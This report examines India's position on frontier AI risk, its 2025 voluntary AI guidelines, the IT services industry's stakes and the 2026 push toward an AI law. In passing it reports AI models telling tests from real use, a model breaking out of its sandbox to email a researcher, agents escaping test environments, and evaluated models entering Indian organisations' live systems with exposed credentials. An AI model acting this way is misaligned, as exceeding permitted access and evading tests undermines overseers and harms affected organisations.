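# India's position on frontier AI risk and the influence of its IT services industry

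## What is frontier AI risk, and what does India have at stake?

India has one of the world's largest populations of AI users and an outsourcing industry that writes, runs and maintains software for companies across the world. It builds none of the most capable AI models, so Indian ministries, banks and software firms pay to use models from the handful of mostly American and Chinese companies that do. India therefore faces the dangers of the most advanced AI mainly as a customer, and the economic effects as a seller of the kind of work that the models increasingly do.

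### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or operating a computer, whereas earlier systems did a single job. India accepted a similar definition when it signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the statement from the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England.

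*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it. The report also includes AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies do it.

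Frontier AI risk is the severe harm that frontier AI models could cause or enable. Cyberattacks are the best documented example. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use general-purpose models in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more, since defenders can search for vulnerabilities in the same way and fix the ones they find.

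The evidence on weapons is less direct. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. This is much weaker evidence than showing that models do give novices such help. An attacker would also need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much of a barrier these still are.

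Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a safety test may miss a dangerous ability. Both findings rest on evidence from before December 2025, and the first is more likely to be out of date because capabilities have advanced quickly since then.

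Sudden economic disruption can come from AI doing people's jobs well and cheaply, without any misuse or malfunction. Bengio and colleagues expect general-purpose AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The early evidence they reviewed showed no effect on overall employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations more exposed to AI. These findings are only mildly reassuring for India, which has specialised in exposed work, because a broad average can hide large local losses.

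### The harms that lead Indian debate

Indian officials usually list other harms of AI before frontier risks. In December 2025 the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), named bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. The government has acted most firmly on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real. Under rules tightened in February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram must remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). When the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation that October, he named safety as its most important subject and deepfakes as his leading example, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations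 next month* (2026).

These harms can be serious, but most of them do not require a frontier model. A small or outdated model can produce a convincing fake, or reject loan applicants because of the district they live in. International assessments differ slightly on which harms count as frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, but they kept AI-generated material used for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse. Qiao and colleagues include damage to the integrity of information as one of their five areas of frontier risk. Deepfakes are therefore a borderline case, while bias and exclusion are mostly not frontier risks.

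The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm call for different remedies. Qiao and colleagues recommend quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds that developers set in advance and a way to shut the system down. India can respond to the first kind by itself, for example by ordering a platform to delete a video. Testing before release depends on the companies that build the models, and India has much less influence over them.

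Indian officials know about the larger risks. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the voluntary guidelines that the government released in November 2025, lists cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to national security alongside bias and deepfakes. Vaishnaw's foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues commends thresholds for dangerous capabilities, then ties AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. The Indian debate differs from the international one in which risks it emphasises and which ones binding rules cover.

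### Who makes Indian AI policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI. Its minister, Vaishnaw, also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, is the ministry's senior civil servant, and much of what outsiders learn about Indian AI policy comes from his speeches and interviews.

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, works on long-term strategy and has no power to regulate. The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the government on science and technology, including AI, across ministries.

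Nasscom, the technology trade association, is the industry's main representative. Its more than 3,500 member companies include multinationals and start-ups as well as the big Indian outsourcing firms, so its positions are not simply those of the outsourcing firms. Government and industry also work closely together. The expert council for NITI Aayog's roadmap for the sector, *India's Technology Services* (February 2026), included a Nasscom senior vice president and the chief executives of Tech Mahindra and Genpact, two large outsourcing companies.

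### What India has at stake

Part of India's stake is security. Much of daily life in India relies on shared digital systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts, so a large cyberattack could cause widespread disruption. In July 2026, Krishnan said that digitisation had brought large gains but had also exposed people and businesses to threats ranging from petty fraud to cyber warfare against national infrastructure (The Pioneer, *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats*, 2026). He added that AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and said India had "no other option" but to build its own AI and security capacity.

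The other part is the IT services industry, which includes companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. They write and run software and handle business processes for foreign clients. Business Today's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* describes a traditional model in which a company won a contract in the United States or Europe, moved the work to India, added people and billed for more hours. Revenue therefore grew with headcount, so a tool that reduces the hours a job takes also reduces the bill.

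Published figures for the industry's revenue range from $265 billion to $315 billion, but they measure different things. The lower figure comes from NITI Aayog, which labels it 2024 and takes it from Nasscom's 2025 review. The higher figure is an estimate for FY26, the year to March 2026, from Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), and it covers the whole technology industry, including hardware. The lower figure probably excludes hardware, because it is below Nasscom's original FY25 figure of $282.6 billion by about the size of the hardware business. Nasscom has since raised that FY25 figure to $297 billion, as Outlook Business' *Indian tech industry revenues to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26* notes. The difference between $265 billion and $315 billion therefore greatly overstates the industry's growth, which was 6.1% in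 FY26 on Nasscom's like-for-like count.

The best single figure is $315 billion for FY26, since it is the most recent and Nasscom publishes its parts:

| Segment | FY26 revenue, estimate | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| IT services | $149 billion | Write, run and maintain clients' software and systems |
| Engineering research and development | $63 billion | Design products, and the software inside them, for manufacturers and others |
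| Business process management | $59 billion | Handle clients' routine operations, such as payroll, claims and customer support |
| Software products | $23 billion | Sell their own software |
| Hardware | $21 billion | Sell equipment |

IT services and business process management, the classic outsourcing trades, together bring in $208 billion, about two-thirds of the industry's total revenue. Not all of that goes to Indian companies, because Nasscom also counts global capability centres, the Indian offices that foreign companies own and staff themselves. These centres may gain from the same changes that hurt outsourcing firms.

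Exports bring in $246 billion, or 78% of the industry's revenue. DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook* puts the share at 83.5%, which fits the same export figure if total revenue excludes hardware. Almost 60% of the sector's exports go to the United States, according to NITI Aayog, so American companies' decisions affect the industry more than Indian customers' decisions do.

The industry employed 5.95 million people in FY26, up 2.3% from the year before, according to Nasscom figures reported by Outlook Business. That is roughly one in a hundred Indian workers. NITI Aayog puts the industry's contribution at nearly 7% of GDP, but this figure appears to be its revenue as a share of an economy of about $3.9 trillion. GDP counts only the value an industry adds, after subtracting the goods and services it buys from others, so the true contribution is likely somewhat smaller, though still very large for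 so few workers.

### The puzzle

One might expect India to want frontier AI to slow down. Each improvement in a model's ability to write and test software lowers the price of what India's outsourcing companies sell, an effect the industry calls AI deflation, and a slower pace would give several million people longer to adjust. Investors have already acted on the threat. By August 2026, the Nifty IT index of ten Indian IT companies had fallen by a fifth since the start of the year. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News, said that among the world's software businesses, the industry was "the most obvious victim" of worries about AI.

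The government has nonetheless pushed for speed. "Innovation over Restraint" is one of the seven principles in the 2025 guidelines, and the Press Information Bureau describes the country's approach as a "deployment-first philosophy". NITI Aayog calls AI the most immediate and transformative disruptor the sector faces, and urges companies to build AI agents into every stage of their work and aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more. It also says that a strong position in AI agents would lay the ground for artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence, usually understood as AI that matches and then far exceeds human ability across the board. Its roadmap presents this sequence as a source of technological leadership, while many people who worry about frontier risk fear it.

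In June 2026 the news agency ANI reported, in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), that Krishnan had discussed with American officials how India could rely on frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude without the risk of an abrupt cutoff. His focus on supply suggests that the Indian government worries more about losing access to frontier AI than about the pace of its development.

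India controls how AI is adopted at home but not how it is developed at the frontier. Slowing adoption at home would do little for India's outsourcing companies, because their customers are mostly abroad and will use AI whatever the Indian government decides. The government could therefore consistently push its own companies to adopt AI quickly while pressing other countries to develop it more slowly. It is harder to explain why a country with so much to lose has promoted adoption and access but put so little effort into slowing frontier development. India's position on regulation has begun to change. By October 2026 Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). But a law on the use of AI in India would not by itself slow anyone's research.

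The influence of outsourcing companies is an obvious possible explanation for India's position, since they have a great deal to lose and good access to policymakers. Their interests are mixed, though, because the firms that lose billable hours to AI also hope to earn fees for installing it. Nasscom put the industry's AI revenue at $10–12 billion in FY26, between 3% and 4% of its total revenue.

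## What do India's 2025 guidelines say about the risks of advanced AI?

India's November 2025 guidelines name several frontier risks, including loss of control, but are not binding. They fall between two earlier government positions, a promise not to regulate AI and an attempt to make companies ask permission before releasing it.

### From no law to a permission rule, and back

On 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw told parliament that the government had no plans for an AI law and did not intend to regulate the technology's growth. A few days earlier, the head of Zoho, an Indian software company, had asked the government to regulate AI immediately, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. But Vaishnaw's written reply, which Deccan Herald quoted, acknowledged ethical concerns and pointed to NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI.

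*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) draws on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. It reports that MeitY preferred a light touch, while factions elsewhere in government wanted more rules. One official who worked on AI policy said MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

The government went much further on 1 March 2024, when MeitY's advisory to internet platforms, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model. Companies also had to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable, prevent bias and threats to the integrity of elections, and report back within 15 days. A national election was approaching, and Google's Gemini chatbot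 had just caused controversy with its answers about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*.

Start-up founders and investors objected. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the legal site IPRMENTLAW. On 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said in posts reproduced by The Wire that only large platforms would need permission, although the text addressed "all intermediaries or platforms". He called the process an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. The Wire said it was still unclear which law the ministry was relying on. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. This one did, however, threaten prosecution for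 breaches of the laws behind it.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). An official later suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the original was another agency's idea, but this account is convenient for MeitY and rests on one anonymous source. CeRAI, a research centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras, defended the advisory as timely and concluded from the reversal that the government should have consulted more widely.

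The permission rule would have given the government some control over which models reached Indian users, but it was poorly designed for frontier risk. It set no capability threshold and defined neither "under-testing" nor "unreliable". A weak chatbot that made false statements would have needed permission, while a far more capable model might not have if its developer considered it fully tested.

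### The seven principles

MeitY published a draft report on AI governance in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. That July, it assigned the final drafting to a committee of officials, academics and industry figures led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The final text, which the Press Information Bureau published in November, is 43 pages long, excluding the glossary and annexes.

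The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** people will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology and the organisations that build and supervise it.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** governance should encourage adoption, and innovators should act responsibly.
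- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should design and test systems to avoid discrimination, especially against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** a company's responsibility should depend on its role, the risk of harm and the care it is expected to take.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should receive clear explanations, where this is technically feasible.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should detect anomalies and give early warning, and developers should use resources efficiently.

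The "Innovation over Restraint" principle matters most for frontier risk, and its wording is narrower than its name. The full wording is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker. If a regulator expects the same balance of benefit and harm from allowing a new medical chatbot as from delaying it, the principle favours allowing it. If allowing the chatbot looks more dangerous than delaying it, other things are not equal and the principle does not apply.

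The guidelines put innovation ahead of restraint only when other things are equal, but the principle is likely to carry more weight than that in practice. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary lists the priority of innovation over restraint among its key takeaways without that condition. The condition is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether other things are equal when nobody has measured the risk. An official who treats an unproven risk as no risk will favour innovation nearly every time.

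Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, was more cautious at the launch, saying the spirit of the framework was "Do No Harm", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). That phrase is not one of the seven principles.

### Applications first, new laws later

The committee chose to govern the applications of AI through existing sectoral regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank would oversee a bank's lending model, for example, and the medical research council would advise on a diagnostic tool. This is sensible because the same model can serve a hospital or a call centre, and each sector's regulator understands what can go wrong in that sector. India also has many more companies that build on AI models than companies that train them.

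The approach works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that can find vulnerabilities in power-grid software threatens the grid even if no Indian company deploys it, because the attacker may be abroad. Under this approach, an Indian regulator can tell the grid operator to improve its defences but has no role in deciding whether the developer tested the model properly. The committee could have chosen a different approach. Mohanty and Sahu had reported in 2024 that Microsoft wanted new laws for "highly capable AI foundation models".

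The committee wrote that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". Mohanty and Sahu had found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. The committee's conclusion is weak evidence of industry influence because many people with no commercial interest had reached the same one.

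To support it, the committee matched seven AI harms to laws that already cover them. The harms include deepfake impersonation, misleading advertisements, discrimination in hiring and stock market manipulation. None of the seven is a frontier risk, although a separate annex covers cybersecurity rules. The committee also called for an urgent search for gaps in the law. Its main example was India's law against prenatal sex selection, which may need updating because AI could determine a foetus's sex from medical scans.

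The guidelines end with an action plan in three undated stages. In the short term, the government would set up new bodies, develop an Indian system for classifying risks and encourage voluntary commitments. In the medium term, it would publish standards, open a national database of AI incidents and amend existing laws where needed. The long-term list includes new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities". Laws that account for capabilities could cover what models can do before they have done any damage. The committee also expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. The government began planning an AI law within a year.

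### Which frontier risks the committee named

The chapter on risk mitigation sorts the dangers of AI into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. The main frontier risks receive uneven treatment:

| Risk | Treatment in the guidelines | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
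| Cyberattacks | Appear under malicious use and national security, with a further paragraph on threat intelligence | Confidential incident reports, and monitoring by CERT-In, the national cyber response team |
| Loss of control | Has its own category, a passage of about 160 words and a paragraph on AI agents | Human oversight, automatic cut-offs, monitoring and audit trails |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No mention | None |
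| Large-scale job losses | No category; labour appears as a research topic | Forecasting by the AI Safety Institute |

The omissions look deliberate, or at least informed. The guidelines cite Mohanty and Sahu's paper, whose list of thirteen risks includes biological and chemical weapons, job displacement and superintelligence, and Mohanty sat on the drafting committee. The omission of job losses is especially striking because India has so much outsourcing work to lose. The committee expected wide adoption of AI to raise productivity and create jobs.

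The guidelines give loss of control less space than a consent-based scheme for sharing data, which takes up about 250 words. They give deepfakes more space than either and discuss them more urgently. The committee called deepfakes "a growing menace to society" that required immediate action. However, loss of control is the only risk for which the chapter recommends that someone "require" safeguards, in this case human oversight in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure. The other recommendations use softer verbs, such as "encourage" and "guide".

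The committee mostly treats control as a matter of how organisations operate AI. It says a person should be able to review or override an AI system's output at critical points. Where the system acts too fast for a person to follow, as in high-speed trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers, which halt the system automatically. These are sensible protections for an Indian bank or power company, but they would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control abroad, since no Indian operator could override it.

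In a separate passage on foresight, the guidelines warn that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" to communicate with each other and cause a "disruptive loss of control". The introduction cites some experts who expect AI to outperform humans at scientific research and other work within a decade, and raises the question of what this would mean for governance. In response, the committee mainly proposes keeping the rules flexible and studying the future through research and simulation exercises.

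### Evidence of harm

The committee considered it critical to base India's risk assessment system on "empirical evidence of harm". Much of this evidence would come from the national incident database. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report problems without fear of penalties, and officials would look for patterns in these reports. The guidelines also tell regulators to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being".

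This is useful because foreign lists of AI risks may overlook Indian problems, such as prenatal sex selection. A demand for evidence also makes it harder for officials to repeat the March 2024 advisory, which imposed a sweeping requirement after a political controversy.

Rare catastrophes leave no such record before they happen. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a database of past incidents provides little evidence about either when the event has never occurred. If a certain kind of disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 90% chance of the database showing none in ten years, and officials could easily mistake this for safety. Deepfakes and unfair loan decisions would fill the database and attract most of the attention. One legal expert told Mohanty and Sahu that regulation should be based on risk and not on harm, "because the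 harm has already occurred".

The committee's approach to liability has a similar weakness. It left enforcement to each regulator and stressed the rule of law, but it also noted the Reserve Bank committee's advice that regulators tolerate first-time or one-off errors. That tolerance makes sense when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, but if an error could be catastrophic, regulators most need to prevent the first one.

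The committee can reasonably reply that it recommended starting human oversight, safety testing and planning for future scenarios straight away, without waiting for a disaster, and that its instruction to regulators covers threats as well as present harm. Officials can also learn about the larger danger before anyone gets hurt, through laboratory tests and near misses in which a model deceives its testers or an agent breaks out of a test environment. A country with limited regulatory capacity has good reason to ask for such evidence before it imposes costs on companies.

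Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on what counts as an incident, which the guidelines define inconsistently. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an incident must lead to a specific harm. The glossary uses a broader definition that includes unpredictable behaviour "potentially causing harm". Only the glossary's definition covers near misses, which makes it much better for frontier risk.

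Evidence of this kind appeared in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments in a string of incidents. The committee's chairman, Ravindran, then called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on who may use them (Ravindran and Joshi (2026), *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*). Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate about binding oversight and independent testing. Ravindran's position suggests that demanding evidence can lead to stronger policy when warnings arrive. Such a demand offers less protection against a danger that gives no warning, or one that a foreign company notices and does not disclose.

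### The new bodies

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The group would study emerging risks, look for gaps in the law and issue guidelines on how companies should comply with it. The committee wanted the group to be small but suggested 14 institutions as members, including the home ministry and the university regulator. It did not ask for a law giving the group its own powers, so enforcement would stay with the existing regulators.

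A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new AI capabilities, risks and developments abroad. Its members would include specialists in machine learning, law, public administration and national security. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau still listed creating both bodies as a short-term task.

The AI Safety Institute has the most direct responsibility for frontier risk. Mohanty still called it "proposed" in a 2025 paper on self-regulation that the guidelines cite. In November 2025, Krishnan wrote in the foreword to the guidelines that the IndiaAI Mission had set it up. The committee wanted it to have a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central secretariat works with partner institutions. Its suggested duties include testing AI systems, drafting standards, advising regulators and representing India in the international network of AI safety institutes.

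Neither the guidelines nor the February summary specifies a budget or staff size for the institute. The committee asked for "adequate resources". The IndiaAI Mission as a whole began with about $1.3 billion over five years, according to Mohanty and Sahu, but that money also pays for computing power, Indian models, data and training.

The technical projects the guidelines mention deal with reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions and making models forget particular data. This research is useful, but it reveals little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The guidelines assign the institute to test AI systems but don't explain how it would get access to the most capable foreign models, and they report no tests of those models.

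In October 2026, CERT-In, a separate body, was using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model to look for software vulnerabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Krishnan had said in July that the aim was to "stress-test our systems", according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). This work helps to protect Indian software, but it does not tell the government how dangerous the model is.

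That same October, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) described such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. India had already had a body with that name for at least eleven months, so the headline suggests the institute had made little impression, at least as a tester of models.

### What is binding

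The guidelines have no legal force. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the upper house of parliament that they rely on existing laws and create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. The title of the official release, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), overstates their effect, because voluntary guidelines cannot forbid a company to deploy anything. They also contain no list of high-risk systems.

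Companies must still obey the laws the guidelines refer to. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 limits how companies use personal data, including to train AI. Consumer law covers false claims about AI products, and criminal law covers fraud and impersonation. The Information Technology Act of 2000 conditionally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The committee thought this protection probably would not cover many AI systems that generate content, which could leave chatbot companies more exposed to liability than social media companies. It recommended amending the Act to settle the question.

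The rules on synthetic media, meaning deepfakes and other AI-generated or AI-altered content, are the clearest case of binding regulation written with AI in mind. The government introduced them in 2026 as amendments to its 2021 rules for online platforms. They give users a way to complain and set the three-hour deadline for removing flagged content. Platforms have a strong reason to comply, because they can lose their protection from liability for users' posts if they neglect their duties under the rules.

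The synthetic-media rules deal with content after someone has made it, whatever model they used. The existing rule closest to frontier risk is a 2022 CERT-In directive, which requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their system logs for 180 days. It would apply to an attack carried out with a frontier model, but only after the attack. The guidelines do not describe any of the laws they list as requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in India.

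## Why did the government begin planning an AI law in 2026?

The most likely cause is a new generation of AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Indian regulators began warning about them in April 2026, and by July the IT ministry's most senior civil servant was talking about a law. No official has fully explained the reasons, though, and the law ministers have described so far deals mostly with other problems.

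### From July to December

On 3 July, on the sidelines of a cybersecurity event in Delhi, Krishnan said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for India's initial concerns about AI, such as deepfakes and labour issues, but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). According to Krishnan, he and Vaishnaw had always said they would consider regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". His account is consistent with the 2025 guidelines, which had found a separate law unnecessary only "at this stage".

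Two weeks later he told the business channel NDTV Profit that the United States had been the loudest voice against regulating AI, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also quoted him as wanting "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation. India had exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative. Krishnan warned that it would take some time to design a law that could keep pace with the technology.

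On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said it would form the basis for India's AI regulations. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as additional regulation. The paper was due "in the coming weeks", with no date given. EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say what had changed since December 2025, when the government was still content with existing laws.

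The 30 days ran out on 7 November. On 6 December the paper had still not appeared, and MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects bank transfers and private messages. Anthropic had announced a mathematical breakthrough, which it later said was the discovery of weaknesses in encryption techniques. America's National Security Agency then urged a move to stronger standards. The Free Press Journal's editorial *AI Threat* (2026) described a consensus that no threat was imminent, but MeitY might well have wanted to rewrite parts of its paper on AI safety.

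There are also more mundane explanations for the delay. When Vaishnaw set the deadline on 8 October, he said "I will request the department to come out with" a paper, which suggests that drafting had barely begun. Other government work on AI has also been late. A committee on AI and copyright finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

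MeitY's reason is also a weak one for holding back a consultation, because a consultation is meant to collect views before the government has made up its mind. New models will keep arriving, so if each advance justifies more waiting, the ministry will never find a good time to publish.

### What changed officials' minds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a brief from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes the test results that worried people. In controlled tests, Mythos found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. In another test it broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, reached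 the internet and emailed a researcher, all without being told to.

India had particular reasons to worry. *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, argues that restricting such a model to chosen organisations creates an imbalance between those with access and those without. It also says India needs to update or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure. Organisations without access have to wait for others to find the flaws in their software, and old systems are often hard to repair even after a flaw is found.

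Officials talked about this danger repeatedly in July. On 13 July Krishnan said that Mythos could uncover flaws in widely used software that had survived because they seemed unimportant, cost too much to fix or had escaped notice, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). On 30 July Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house that AI could lower the cost of attacks, speed up the exploitation of flaws and make phishing harder to detect. ANI reported the reply in *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). Krishnan had also spoken on 3 July of the legal process "in AI and cybersecurity". Mythos fits the timing of the policy change better than any other explanation, though none of this proves that it was the cause.

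On 15 October, CERT-In, which is part of MeitY (Hindustan Times, *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, 2026), issued a "Critical" advisory about attacks by AI agents. CERT-In's *Advisories* page describes two kinds. In the first, AI companies told the agency, models they were evaluating went beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The models used passwords and other credentials that the organisations had left exposed to read business records, including personal data. None of the victims had noticed. In the second, criminals used freely available AI hacking tools for financial gain, and cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. Some victims who did not fully clean up their systems suffered a larger attack within days.

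This advisory came between Vaishnaw's promise of a paper and his statement that the risks warranted a law. It may have strengthened his support for a law, and he could have known about the incidents before the public did. But it cannot explain why Krishnan had raised the possibility of a new law in July, unless some of the disclosures were months old when CERT-In published them.

Foreign regulation probably made the change easier without causing it. The Indian government had promised not to hold back innovation, and it could now point out that even the United States had intervened. But the American restrictions are an odd precedent, because they control who may use certain models, and Krishnan had described them a week earlier as a hurdle to India's own access. They do not show that the United States had come to support the kind of law India might write, with duties to users or the public.

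Deepfakes do little to explain the timing of the planned law, although Vaishnaw talks about them most. The government had already tightened its deepfake rules in February under existing law, and in July Krishnan listed deepfakes among the concerns that existing law had handled. On 8 October Vaishnaw called them a nuisance that could cause "huge problems in society", because people believe them and act on them. He may prefer to justify the law with a problem that voters have seen on their phones. Krishnan's list also included labour, which is some evidence that job losses in the outsourcing industry did not prompt the law.

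Encryption is a better explanation for the delay than for the decision to plan a law. It seems to have come up too late to have prompted the decision, since neither Krishnan nor Vaishnaw mentioned it in their reported remarks from July and October.

### What the regulators did in the meantime

Indian regulators acted on AI cyber risks before there was an AI law. CERT-In issued the first warning 19 days after Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), and Prasada gave parliament a list of the agency's other measures. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026) summarises what the Reserve Bank told the companies it supervises.

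| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | CERT-In | Warned that frontier models could find flaws, write the code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help |
| 27 April | Reserve Bank | Advised commercial banks to strengthen their systems against AI-accelerated attacks and to govern their own use of AI |
| May | CERT-In | Published a blueprint for protecting digital infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks |
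| 1 June | Reserve Bank | Issued an advisory on the same threats to payment operators that are not banks |
| June | CERT-In | Issued guidelines requiring equipment makers and technology providers to adopt AI-assisted security testing, continuous monitoring and faster repair of flaws |
| June and July | CERT-In | Ran ten exercises on frontier AI attacks with 345 organisations, in sectors such as power, telecoms, banking and health |

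CERT-In also set up a "war room", a sealed environment where it used other AI models to look for software flaws while India negotiated for access to Mythos. Krishnan called this work a "dry run". The other models offered an estimated 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*. That figure is hard to interpret because a model that finds most of the easy flaws may still miss an important one. Free Press Journal reported in November that when CERT-In got access, ministry sources said it would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

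The outsourcing companies took part as suppliers of software that an attacker might target. In May, Infosys and TCS were among the companies testing their products for weaknesses that Mythos might expose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was particularly concerned with developing patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. The IT services industry therefore has a direct interest in frontier cyber risk, separate from AI's effect on its prices.

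The Reserve Bank had begun work on encryption before the December alarm. On 25 May it set up a committee, Q-SAFE, to examine how quantum computers might threaten the financial system's encryption, and asked for a report within six months, according to *RBI Forms Expert Panel to Secure Financial System from Quantum Cyber Threats* (2026). The bank's published membership list includes a MeitY scientist and the head of the National Payments Corporation, which runs UPI. The committee's original subject was quantum computing, but much of the remedy is the same, because it involves finding where banks use vulnerable encryption and replacing it.

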